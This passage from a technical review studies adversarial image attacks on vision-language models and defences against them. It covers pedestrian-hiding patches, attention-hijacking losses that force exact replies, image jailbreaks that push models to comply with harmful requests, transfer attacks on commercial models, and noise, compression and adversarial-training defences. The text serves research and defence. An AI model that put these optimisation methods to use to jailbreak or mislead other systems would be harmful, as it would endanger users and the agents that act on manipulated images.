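| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

The detectors failed on 18 to 78 per cent of photographs, so replacing a detector with a VLM does not necessarily make a system safer. Liang and colleagues link the type of failure to the output format. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin a box with a special token, so they produce no box if the patch suppresses that token. The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always produce a box, even when it is wrong. A program can detect that something has gone wrong when it receives no box, but a misplaced box looks like any other answer.

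The low failure rates of those three models are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. Liang and colleagues tested only a loss that lowers the probability of the token that opens the box, which suits InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 but does little to change the box's coordinates. A loss like the one in *MissClick* might work better against the other three.

The wording of the request also changed the results. With the same patch, MiniCPM-V 4.6 failed on 9 per cent of photographs when given the prompt used in training, but on 20 to 43 per cent when given three rewordings. InternVL3 failed less often with the rewordings, on 28 to 46 per cent of photographs, down from 58 per cent.

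On 999 street scenes filmed from a moving vehicle, InternVL3 rarely omitted the box but put it in the wrong place in 30 per cent of cases, up from 1 per cent. However, it had found only 28 per cent of these pedestrians without any patch, so the result depends on the minority of scenes it could handle. Liang and colleagues added all the patches digitally, and a printed patch on real clothing might work less well.

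## Why can a small change to an image alter the whole output?

A perturbation of 8/255 is often hard to see, yet it can change a model's entire answer. Most explanations for this come from research on image classifiers. VLMs are more complicated because the image feeds into a language model, which also receives a question.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the main cause is simple addition. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes the score by the same weighted sum of its own values:

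$$w^\top (x+\delta) = w^\top x + w^\top \delta$$

The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, each by the full budget $\epsilon$. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255 the shift is

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 47$$

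Each value contributes only about 0.0003. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows with the square root of $n$:

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.12$$

The aligned perturbation is 388 times as effective as random noise, although it changes no pixel by a larger amount. This fits the tests of verbose images, where random noise left captions at about their normal length.

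Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction set by its weight, raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A neural network they trained on digits with random noise still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial digits, about as many as one trained without the noise. Training on adversarial digits cut this error rate to 18 per cent.

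Close to any given image, a VLM's output changes almost linearly with the pixels, but this evidently does not hold across the whole perturbation budget. If it did, a single step along the sign of the gradient would produce the best possible perturbation, whereas attacks on VLMs usually take dozens to thousands of steps.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks behave linearly, using classifiers whose inputs divide into regions with an exactly linear output inside each. Clean images and their adversarial versions lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that even linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to small changes. One possible reason is that an image's real content is also spread over all $n$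 values, so the ordinary score can grow with the number of pixels too. Adding up many small changes explains how a faint pattern can have a large effect, but it doesn't make every model with many inputs vulnerable.

### Pixels can change gradually and words cannot

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the number of possible inputs in image and text attacks. In MiniGPT-4, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 token positions and can take about 10<sup>362,507</sup> forms. A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10<sup>128</sup>. Even if an attacker can change each color value in an image by at most 8/255, which leaves at most 17 options per value, about 10<sup>185,000</sup> images are still possible.

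A larger space of possible inputs helps an attacker only if they can search it. For an image, one gradient calculation shows how to adjust every pixel at once. For text, the gradient is a poor guide because a token such as "cat" can't be changed slightly, so the program has to try out replacements. Qi and colleagues ran both searches for 5,000 steps with the same loss, and the text search took roughly 12 times as much computation.

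Strictly speaking, an image file is discrete too, but its steps are fine enough for the gradient to remain a good guide after rounding.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, helps separate the effect of having many inputs from the effect of those inputs being continuous. He worked with text-only language models and altered the vectors that represent the first few tokens. Changing one token's vector let an attacker dictate about 24 output tokens in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and about 120 in the larger Pythia-1.4B. When Fort instead replaced tokens with other real tokens in the small model, he needed to replace 8 to 12 of them to dictate a single output token.

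The gap between vectors and tokens is much smaller when measured per bit of input the attacker controls. A vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits, while a choice from 50,000 tokens holds about 16. Fort found that controlling one bit of output took about 22 bits of input through vectors and 8 to 12 through tokens. This suggests that vectors are powerful mainly because they contain so many numbers. But Fort's attack did not limit how far the vectors could move, while someone perturbing a photograph can reach only the vectors that the encoder produces for images close to the original.

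### The likeness to prompt tuning

Developers use the same weakness legitimately in prompt tuning, where they leave a model's weights unchanged and use gradients to learn a few input vectors that make it perform a particular task. In models with over a billion parameters, these vectors amount to less than 0.01 per cent of the total, according to *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). Qi and colleagues call optimising an adversarial input "technically identical to prompt tuning", except that the task is harmful.

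An experiment with coin flips shows why learned vectors can do more than words. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. They then looked for a six-item prefix that would make a network predict flips of a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. Six real flips cannot convey this bias exactly. For example, after one head and five tails, an ideal predictor puts the chance of heads at 25 per cent. Six learned vectors gave optimal predictions and beat all 64 possible sequences of flips, because the vectors could put the network into states that no real sequence produces.

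Even the learned vectors could not make the network predict the flips of a coin that was equally likely to have a bias of 20 or 80 per cent. Genewein and colleagues conclude that prompts draw out what a model has already learned and cannot replace training on something substantially new. The false-fact image of Bailey and colleagues is consistent with this, since the mention of the Tiber came from the model's existing knowledge.

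An adversarial image is a restricted kind of learned prompt, since the attacker sets pixels rather than vectors. Results from Wang and colleagues in *Attention Hijacking* give a rough idea of how much this restriction limits the attack. Ordinary PGD produced the target reply with 91 per cent of unrelated pictures when it optimised free vectors attached to the question, but for only 15 per cent of unrelated questions when it optimised pixels. The comparison is loose because one test changes the picture and the other changes the question.

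The prompt-tuning account may describe the same process as the linear one, but deeper in the model. Language models represent many concepts as directions in their internal vectors, and adding a vector in one of these directions makes the concept more prominent in the output. *SteeringFrames* (2026) reports that an optimised frame around a picture can push the internal state along chosen concept directions. Many small pixel changes then add up to a single shift towards a concept.

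### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the cause to the data. Photographs contain patterns that predict the right label well but mean nothing to people and are easily disrupted by small changes. The researchers call these patterns non-robust features. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them, and an attacker can replace them without changing what a person sees.

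To test this, they perturbed pictures towards a different class and labelled them as that class. For example, a photograph of a dog, altered so that a classifier identified it as a cat, was labelled "cat" in the new training set. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A network trained on these pictures still classified ordinary photographs well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that do help to identify cats.

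Later researchers narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are tied to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these features are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes another group of adversarial samples, called adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots in one set of weights and do not directly use non-robust features.

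VLMs could inherit either weakness. Jain and colleagues note that developers often build VLMs from parts trained separately on images or text. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) adds that many developers freeze the vision encoder while they train the rest of the model, which may leave the encoder undefended unless they retrain it for robustness.

An adversarial image should fool many models if it exploits features shared by a whole dataset, but only one if it exploits a bug in that model's weights. Wang and colleagues found that images optimised to force exact replies from InternVL-2.5 transferred poorly to three other VLMs, so those images probably depend a good deal on the details of one model. The explanation based on features more naturally fits an image that makes a model mistake a dog for a cat.

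### Encoder, connector or language model?

The vision encoder is clearly a weak point, since Zini and colleagues could disrupt a model's descriptions by attacking it alone. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports that 500 successful perturbations changed the image vectors entering the language model by 5.7 per cent on average, and the vectors of the text tokens deep inside it by 2.6 per cent. The paper interprets this as a sign that the attack works mainly on the visual side. But one would expect the text vectors to move less, because the words had not changed, and even a small shift in them can change the answer if it is in the right direction.

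The connector's design can make a model more vulnerable to small image changes. *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2025) compares two types. LLaVA's connector converts each image vector separately, while InstructBLIP uses a Q-former, a small network that condenses the image into 32 vectors. The researchers altered images, with a budget of 8/255, to push either the encoder's output or the connector's output away from its normal value, then measured how well the models answered questions about the images.

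| Model | Connector | Clean | Attack on encoder output | Attack on connector output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Separate conversion | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Separate conversion | 78.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Q-former | 75.5 | 44.9 | 41.5 |
| InstructBLIP-XXL | Q-former | 71.9 | 43.6 | 31.0 |

Attacking the Q-former's output did more damage than attacking the encoder's output, but in LLaVA, attacking the connector's output did not. The number of vectors does not seem to explain this difference, because the pattern for LLaVA stayed the same when the researchers averaged its 576 image vectors down to 36. The Q-former accounts for only part of the gap between the two model families, because most of the gap already appears in the attack on the encoder's output, and the families use different encoders.

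Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, argue that the language model determines whether an attack succeeds. They tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption 200 photographs "A coconut." and tracked how high "coconut" ranked among the model's 152,064 tokens at each layer. In the vectors entering the language model, the perturbation raised the word by 5,724 places for the 38 susceptible photographs and 3,619 places for a sample of the resistant ones. By the last layer, the word was 3,754 places higher than normal for the susceptible group but 1,580 places lower for the resistant group. The groups diverged around layers 15 to 18 of 28.

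This evidence is weaker than it looks. The first shift was more than 50 per cent larger in the susceptible group, so the two groups already differed when they reached the language model. The researchers had also sorted the photographs partly by how well an attack on the encoder alone had worked. They report that once the caption had begun with "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for every photograph, clean or attacked. This looks more like a measurement error than a fixed property of the model, which is how they interpret it. Wang and colleagues made the same model write exact sentences in about 90 per cent of trials with the same budget.

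Why a small change works probably depends on the attacker's goal. Disturbing the image encoder is enough to make a VLM describe the wrong object, but making it output an exact sentence also depends on how the language model responds to unusual image vectors.

### Why an image tuned to one question fails on others

A language model writes each token using the vectors of the tokens before it. Attention scores set how much each vector contributes, and every layer has several heads, each with its own set of scores. Gao, Bai and colleagues earlier mapped which parts of a verbose image influenced the caption. In *Attention Hijacking*, released in May 2026, Wang and colleagues instead studied how the model divides its attention between the image and the question.

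As PGD optimised an image for one question, some attention heads in the middle layers of InternVL-2.5 gradually gave the image more weight than the question. With a different question, the attack worked where this pattern persisted and failed where it did not. A likely reason is that the perturbation had been optimised to produce the target reply only with the original wording. If the reply still depends heavily on the question, new wording can lead the model to answer normally.

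Their method therefore adds a term to the usual loss on the target text:

$$L_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{l,h} \sum_{y} \max\!\Big(0,\; r - \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{image}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{text}} + \tau}\Big)^2$$

For each layer $l$, head $h$ and target token $y$, $\bar{A}_{\text{image}}$ is the average attention to an image vector and $\bar{A}_{\text{text}}$ is the average to a question token. The constant $\tau$ only prevents division by zero. The threshold $r$ is 1.5, and the penalty covers a random 40 per cent of heads in every layer. If an image vector gets half as much attention as a question token, the penalty is (1.5 − 0.5)² = 1. At a ratio of 1.5 the penalty is zero, leaving the search to optimise for the target text. Because these are averages per token, a picture with 256 vectors would at that ratio get 24 times as much total attention as a question of 16 tokens.

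Each cell in the table gives the percentages of exact matches in the main test at 16/255 for the original question, for rewordings and for unrelated questions.

| Model | PGD | Attention Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69 / 52 / 24 | 98 / 86 / 67 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 93 / 34 / 4 | 98 / 97 / 96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27 / 12 / 2 | 88 / 79 / 66 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 96 / 83 / 30 | 98 / 89 / 65 |

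On a second set of pictures, the method succeeded with 59 to 87 per cent of unrelated questions, depending on the model. With a budget of 4/255, it also made InternVL-2.5 give one target reply to 74 per cent of unrelated questions.

The attention term accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the method still succeeded every time on InternVL-2.5 with the original question, but its success rate on unrelated questions fell from 99.6 to 14 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the observed pattern alone, because only the attention term changed. An attack can still force an exact reply without the term, so attention better explains why an image keeps working across questions than why it works at all.

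Making the model pay more attention to the image is not enough for an attack to work well. In one variant, the loss pushed the model to ignore the question entirely and spread its attention evenly over the image, but the success rate on unrelated questions was only 20 per cent. Requiring even attention may have been the problem, since it prevents the model from concentrating on the most useful image vectors.

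### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

The comparisons with random noise show that a perturbation has to point in a particular direction, as all the explanations above assume, so these models are not simply fragile. The evidence also suggests that how an image can force a reply is a separate question from why the same image still works when the user asks something else. Attention is mainly relevant to the second question.

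It is much harder to say how much each of the other causes contributes. An image gives an attacker many inputs, and their values are nearly continuous. Fort could compare these two factors only in text models. Non-robust features and additive effects can also act together, because a network can detect a fragile pattern by adding up many small differences between pixels.

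## Do the attacks work on models whose weights the attacker lacks?

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can make an image using another model, called a surrogate, and then try it on the target. How well this works depends largely on what the image is meant to do. Images meant to force a specific reply rarely work on models the attacker did not train them on, but images meant to make a model misidentify an object often do, even on recent commercial models.

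### Images that dictate a reply

Bailey and colleagues trained images to make LLaVA-13B produce a fixed sentence, then showed them to BLIP-2, another open VLM. The images never worked there, and images trained on BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. The group then trained one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together, by minimising the sum of the two losses over the training instructions $c$:

$$\min_{x} \sum_{c \in C} \big[ L_{\text{LLaVA}}(x, c) + L_{\text{InstructBLIP}}(x, c) \big]$$

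This image produced the sentence 99.8 per cent of the time on LLaVA and 80.6 per cent of the time on InstructBLIP. It never produced the sentence on BLIP-2, although BLIP-2 uses the same vision encoder as InstructBLIP.

The image did lower BLIP-2's loss on the target sentence, from about 5 to between 3 and 4. Bailey and colleagues take this as a sign that images trained on more models might eventually transfer. But if these losses are averages per token, the typical probability of a target token rose only from about 0.7 per cent to between 2 and 5 per cent. Even at 5 per cent per token, a ten-token sentence would appear about once in ten trillion attempts.

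Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on a much larger scale in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built. Most of the models belonged to Prismatic, a family that combines various encoders and language models in a common design, so the researchers could vary one part at a time. They optimised images to make a model comply with harmful requests and set no limit on how much the pixels could change. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the replies were, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of replies to the same image before optimisation.

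Every image worked on the model used to make it but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. The group then trained single images on eight models at once, using three different sets of eight. Each image worked on all eight models it was trained on and on none outside that set.

The attacks transferred only between closely related models. Four of the models started from the same encoder, language model and random connector weights, and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image made on one of them raised the ratings on the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40 per cent on the same model after three passes, compared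 with about 30 per cent for an ordinary image.

Training an image on eight close relatives of the target brought the ratings almost to their maximum, but the image never worked on one model, whose developers had first trained the connector on its own and then together with the language model. That model had started from the same parts as the others, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the connector largely determines whether an image transfers.

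They also suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom, since it can vary in far more ways than a short text. The search can therefore find an image that works on each of the eight models separately, without finding a weakness they share. This would explain why attacking eight models took no more steps than attacking one.

An earlier study had reported that such images transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it counted any reply that did not open with a refusal as a success, even nonsense, and gave no success rates for ordinary images. When they entered one of its example requests without an image, the model gave nearly the same reply as in the study. They don't claim that transfer is impossible, and *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that images made on Qwen-VL had average success rates of 17 to 35 per cent on three older commercial models.

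Attacks that need an exact output have done worse. The malicious screen patches failed on a version of Llama 3.2 Vision that the attackers had not trained them on. In *Repeat-After-Me*, images made on other models almost never forced an exact tool call.

### Images that change what a model sees

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, describe a method called M-Attack-V2 that uses no language model at all. The attacker chooses a target picture and alters a source picture until four public CLIP encoders produce similar embeddings for the two. Leaving out some refinements, the attack solves

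$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{KM} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big( E_m(T_k(x+\delta)),\; E_m(x_{\text{target}}) \big)$$

where $E_m$ is one of the $M$ encoders and $T_k$ cuts out a random part of the picture. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The crops are meant to keep the perturbation from depending on details of one encoder or one framing. The earlier M-Attack used a single crop at each step, and Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive steps were almost unrelated even when the crops overlapped heavily. The encoder's grid of squares stays fixed, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes what every square contains. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops. If the parts specific to each crop are unrelated, averaging cuts their variance to a tenth and leaves the part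 common to all ten unchanged.

The researchers had each commercial model describe the altered picture. GPT-6.1 Sol then scored how well the description matched the target picture, and a score above 0.3 out of 1 counted as a success. A second test checked the description for keywords that people had written for the target, such as its main subject and setting. The budget was 16/255. The last column gives the best result of AttackVLM, an older method that matches whole pictures using one encoder.

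| Model | Success, 100 pairs | Success, 1,000 pairs | All keywords present, 100 pairs | AttackVLM, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 53% | 20% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 52% | 16% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 61% | 18% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | – | 48% | 2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 97% | 47% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 88% | 35% | 2% |

The attacker clearly influences what these models report strongly, but the main success rates are a poor measure of how precise that influence is. A description can score above 0.3 if it mentions the right kind of object in the wrong scene. On the two hardest models, at most a fifth of the descriptions contained every keyword.

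The figures from 100 pairs are also noisy. In three tests with apparently the same settings, the rate for GPT-6 Luna was 58, 72 and 76 per cent. The figures from 1,000 pairs are more reliable, and they are lower for every model tested at both sample sizes.

Success also depends on a fairly large perturbation. The method succeeded on 44 to 51 per cent of pairs for the three GPT-6 models at 8/255, but on 13 to 20 per cent at 4/255. Even people who knew that some pictures had been altered missed most of the altered ones, picking out 42 per cent at 16/255 and 27 per cent at 8/255.

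Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, retested M-Attack-V2 on 1,000 pairs with a stricter threshold of 0.5. It succeeded on 32 per cent of pairs for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 67 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Their method also matches small regions of the two pictures and varies brightness and colour during the optimisation. It succeeded on 61, 81 and 76 per cent of pairs for the same models, and averaged 67 per cent across five models.

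The two studies used different models and judges, so the lower rates for M-Attack-V2 cannot be attributed to the threshold alone. Still, the details of a test can greatly affect the success rate. AnyAttack, the noise-making network that VisInject used, succeeded on 19 to 49 per cent of pairs in the 100-pair tests by Zhao and colleagues, but on less than 1 per cent in the tests by Jia and colleagues.

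### Can both findings be right?

Bailey and colleagues noted that the attacks known to transfer change the data in a picture, whereas theirs hid instructions in it. The two kinds of attack may transfer differently because VLMs share many visual features but differ in how they turn image vectors into text. Encoders learn from similar photographs, so if several encode a perturbation as a cat, another probably will too. Each connector then learns to convert "cat" into a form its own language model can use. But nothing in this training makes different models produce the same web address from the same faint pattern.

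Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed a version of this explanation and tested it. They start with a model that computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is an internal vector and $w$ a set of weights. A second model uses a rotated internal vector, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and compensates with the weights $Q^\top w$. The two models give identical outputs for every input, so any change to the input affects both equally. But suppose an attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal vector instead. The output then changes by

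$$w \cdot \delta \;\text{ in the first model and }\; w \cdot (Q\delta) \;\text{ in the second.}$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation, the best attack on the first model is as likely to lower the second model's output as to raise it. If each internal vector has $H$ numbers, the effect on the second model is typically about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large as on the first, or about 1.2 per cent for $H = 4{,}096$.

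Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts on a language model much as this internal attack does. They compared how different VLMs represented the same 100 pictures. No two models had similar vectors just after the connector, but by the last layer, models with the same language model again represented the pictures similarly.

They then optimised the vectors just after the connector instead of the pixels, and these attacks did transfer to other VLMs. The language models apparently responded similarly to the same vectors, which suggests that the connector is the main obstacle to transfer. The language models in this test were probably closely related, because in another of the group's experiments, learned input vectors did not transfer between independently developed language models.

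One weakness of the analogy with an internal attack is that pixels are the input to the VLM as a whole, and the proof shows that input attacks transfer perfectly between models that compute the same function. M-Attack-V2 also works through pixels, and it transfers. More plausibly, VLMs give similar answers for pictures with recognisable content, because their training rewards that, and give different answers for the unusual patterns that force an arbitrary sentence.

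Even the visual features are only partly shared. In tests on older models, Zhao and colleagues made images on two DINOv2 encoders, which learn from pictures without captions. Those images succeeded on 91 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o but only 5 per cent for Claude 3.7. Images made on two CLIP encoders that use 32-pixel squares succeeded on 79 and 70 per cent, respectively. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks can transfer well from one image-text model to another but poorly in the other direction.

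Part of the contrast between the two bodies of evidence may come from how much the methods have been refined. AttackVLM is also designed to change what a model sees, and it succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time on the six commercial models. Attacks of this kind became effective only after researchers added more encoders, varied crops and other techniques for transfer, and few attacks that dictate replies have been refined as much. However, the available evidence suggests that refinement alone would not be enough. Training on eight models did not help Schaeffer and colleagues, and *Answer It or Not?* (2026) found that several standard transfer techniques brought little improvement when images made on BLIP-2 were used to control InstructBLIP's answers, even though the two models use the same encoder, which should have made transfer relatively easy.

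The studies also define success differently. Bailey and colleagues required an exact sentence, while M-Attack-V2 needs only a rough match. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because Schaeffer and colleagues used a graded rating and still found almost no transfer between unrelated models.

A direct test would compare attacks that target the description of another picture with attacks that target an equally long sentence that no ordinary picture would prompt, using the same surrogates, pictures, budget and transfer techniques. If both transferred equally well to unrelated models, the explanation would be wrong. If dictated sentences regularly transferred between models with independently trained connectors, that would also be strong evidence against it. None of these studies makes the full comparison.

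### Products built on open weights

These transfer failures do not protect a product that runs an unmodified open model, because the attacker can run the attack directly on the same weights.

Many developers fine-tune (further train) an open model on their own data, which often changes the weights only slightly. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, giving 13 related models including the original. Harmful input vectors optimised on one of these models often worked just as well on the others. The internal vectors of any two of the models had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

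An attacker who works with pixels has a harder task. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), images made with ordinary PGD on Qwen2-VL rarely worked on its fine-tuned versions. The paper's method simulates changes that fine-tuning might make to the encoder, so that the image has to work on many slightly different models. It also adds a text prompt that steers the language model. This method succeeded more than 86 per cent of the time on the fine-tuned versions, including some that developers had tuned for safety. That figure is for the image and the prompt together, so it doesn't show how well the image would work alone. It would apply more to a user attacking the product than to a stranger who controls only an image on a web page.

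A developer who fine-tunes an open model should therefore not assume that its weaknesses are gone. Weaknesses can survive larger changes too. The patches made using the parent model of OpenVLA, a robot model, still disrupted OpenVLA.

### Closed models

For a closed model, the better-supported risk from a faint perturbation is that the model misdescribes the picture. It might describe the wrong product to a shopper or miss an object a moderator is looking for. In the main tests, models only had to describe images, so the results don't establish how often such mistakes would lead to harmful actions. But an agent that chooses by looking at pictures could act on the mistake. In Paredes La Torre's tests, images made with public CLIP encoders caused shopping agents to buy the wrong item.

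Closed models seem harder to attack than open ones. In the 1,000-pair tests by Jia and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 averaged 75 per cent on six open models and 54 per cent on six commercial ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes this kind of gap to larger differences between the surrogate and the target.

Newer versions of a model can be more vulnerable than older ones. M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 99 per cent of pairs on GPT-4o to about 60 per cent on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 67 per cent on Claude 3.7 to 97 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge changed between the older and newer tests, but that probably doesn't explain why the rate fell for GPT and rose for Claude.

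Testing images in advance, as Schlarmann and Hein suggested, also helps against closed models. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one working image 89 per cent of the time. Some pairs of pictures are harder than others, so the figure for a particular pair could be much lower. An attacker can also use queries instead of a surrogate, as ChronoPatch did to lengthen the replies of three commercial models.

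## Which defences help, and by how much?

A defender can alter the image before the model reads it, retrain the model, compare several answers, or limit which actions the model's output can trigger. Of the defences researchers have tested against strong attacks, training the vision encoder on adversarial images from the start has helped most. With such an encoder and some further training, LLaVA correctly answered about 30 per cent of questions about attacked images, up from zero. The ordinary model scores 55 per cent on clean images.

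Defences also differ in how much computation they need. According to *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026), retraining takes a lot of computation and may not cover every attack, while adapting the model to each input slows it down. Altering the picture or its vectors requires no training, but the protection depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about the defence.

### Noise and compression

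Bailey and colleagues tried two simple defences against the images that made LLaVA write a fixed sentence: adding random noise to every pixel value, and saving the picture as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. Images with larger perturbation budgets survived more noise, and moving patches survived high levels of both noise and compression. People can also make out the words and symbols in those patches when a picture is noisy. The two defences were therefore least effective against the most conspicuous images. The group had not trained any of the images to survive noise or compression, so an attacker who did might get better results.

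Xu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B under attack on VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. With an attack budget of 2/255 and no defence, the model answered 45 per cent of questions correctly. JPEG compression raised this to 68 per cent, and small random changes to the picture raised it to 70 per cent. On clean pictures with no defence, accuracy was 86 per cent.

Random noise can also help against much stronger attacks. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added it to attacked pictures that had brought LLaVA's scores close to zero. The scores recovered to roughly the level of models with specially trained encoders, and performance on clean pictures hardly changed. The noise moved the attacked pictures' vectors back towards those of the clean originals, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.53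 to 0.71. It moved clean pictures' vectors much less. The attack seems to leave the vectors in a position where noise easily moves them.

Warning the model in the prompt that the picture might be altered brought only marginal gains.

### Why a defence can look stronger than it is

A defence may stop an attack only because it hides the gradient. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model reads the picture. Values of 122 and 123 both become 128, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. PGD relies on the gradient, so it makes no progress, although harmful images still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can often find such an image by computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent.

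Randomness hides the gradient less completely. Suppose that raising one pixel value increases the attacker's objective by 1 unit on average, but that the effect varies from one noise pattern to the next with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a gradient from a single pattern has the right sign only 58 per cent of the time. An average over 100 patterns has it 98 per cent of the time. Attackers therefore optimise the expected loss, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

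$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[ L\big(f(T_r(x+\delta), q),\, y\big) \big]$$

Here $T_r$ is the defence's transformation with random setting $r$. The program estimates the expectation by averaging over several settings at each step. M-Attack-V2 similarly averages over random crops to make its images transfer to other models.

Malik and colleagues tested their noise defence against this kind of attack, and the noise still helped substantially. But they warn that it does not protect against a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access. They call their setting black-box, even though the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, because the attacker does not know what happens to the picture at test time.

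Other researchers use "white-box" for tests in which the attacker is also unaware of the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes a common procedure for CLIP, in which researchers make the adversarial images on the undefended model and then switch the defence on. This is a realistic test of an attacker who has downloaded a public model and does not know what defence a company has added to it, but it gives little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who finds out.

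An attacker who doesn't know about a defence may still defeat it by using a larger budget. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) found in *ReACT-CLIP* that existing test-time defences for CLIP degrade sharply as attacks strengthen, because they correct every picture by an amount suited to a narrow range of budgets. Their method compares how far a picture's vectors drift under weak and strong noise, and uses the difference to set the amount of correction for that picture.

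### Training the encoder on attacked pictures

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step, the program perturbs the training pictures to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower it again:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, q,\, y) \Big]$$

Adversarial training with three attack steps per update takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training. Bailey and colleagues also noted that the best accuracy under attacks within 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, rose only from 66 to 71 per cent between October 2020 and August 2023.

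Most defences of this kind for VLMs retrain only the vision encoder. FARE and Sim-CLIP, for example, keep the retrained encoder's vectors close to those of the original CLIP, so that a developer can swap the new encoder into an existing VLM. Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the vectors close limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead took encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained without this constraint, and trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with each one.

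Training a whole VLM for every candidate encoder is expensive, so they devised a quicker test. It learns one linear map $W$ from the robust encoder's vectors $\phi_r(x)$ to CLIP's vectors $\phi_c(x)$ by minimising

$$L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

averaged over the training pictures. The program then classifies new pictures, attacked with a budget of 1/255, by comparing the mapped vectors with CLIP's vectors for the names of the classes. A linear map can rearrange the information in an encoder's vectors but cannot add any. An encoder should therefore do well only if its vectors already contain the kind of meaning that CLIP links to words.

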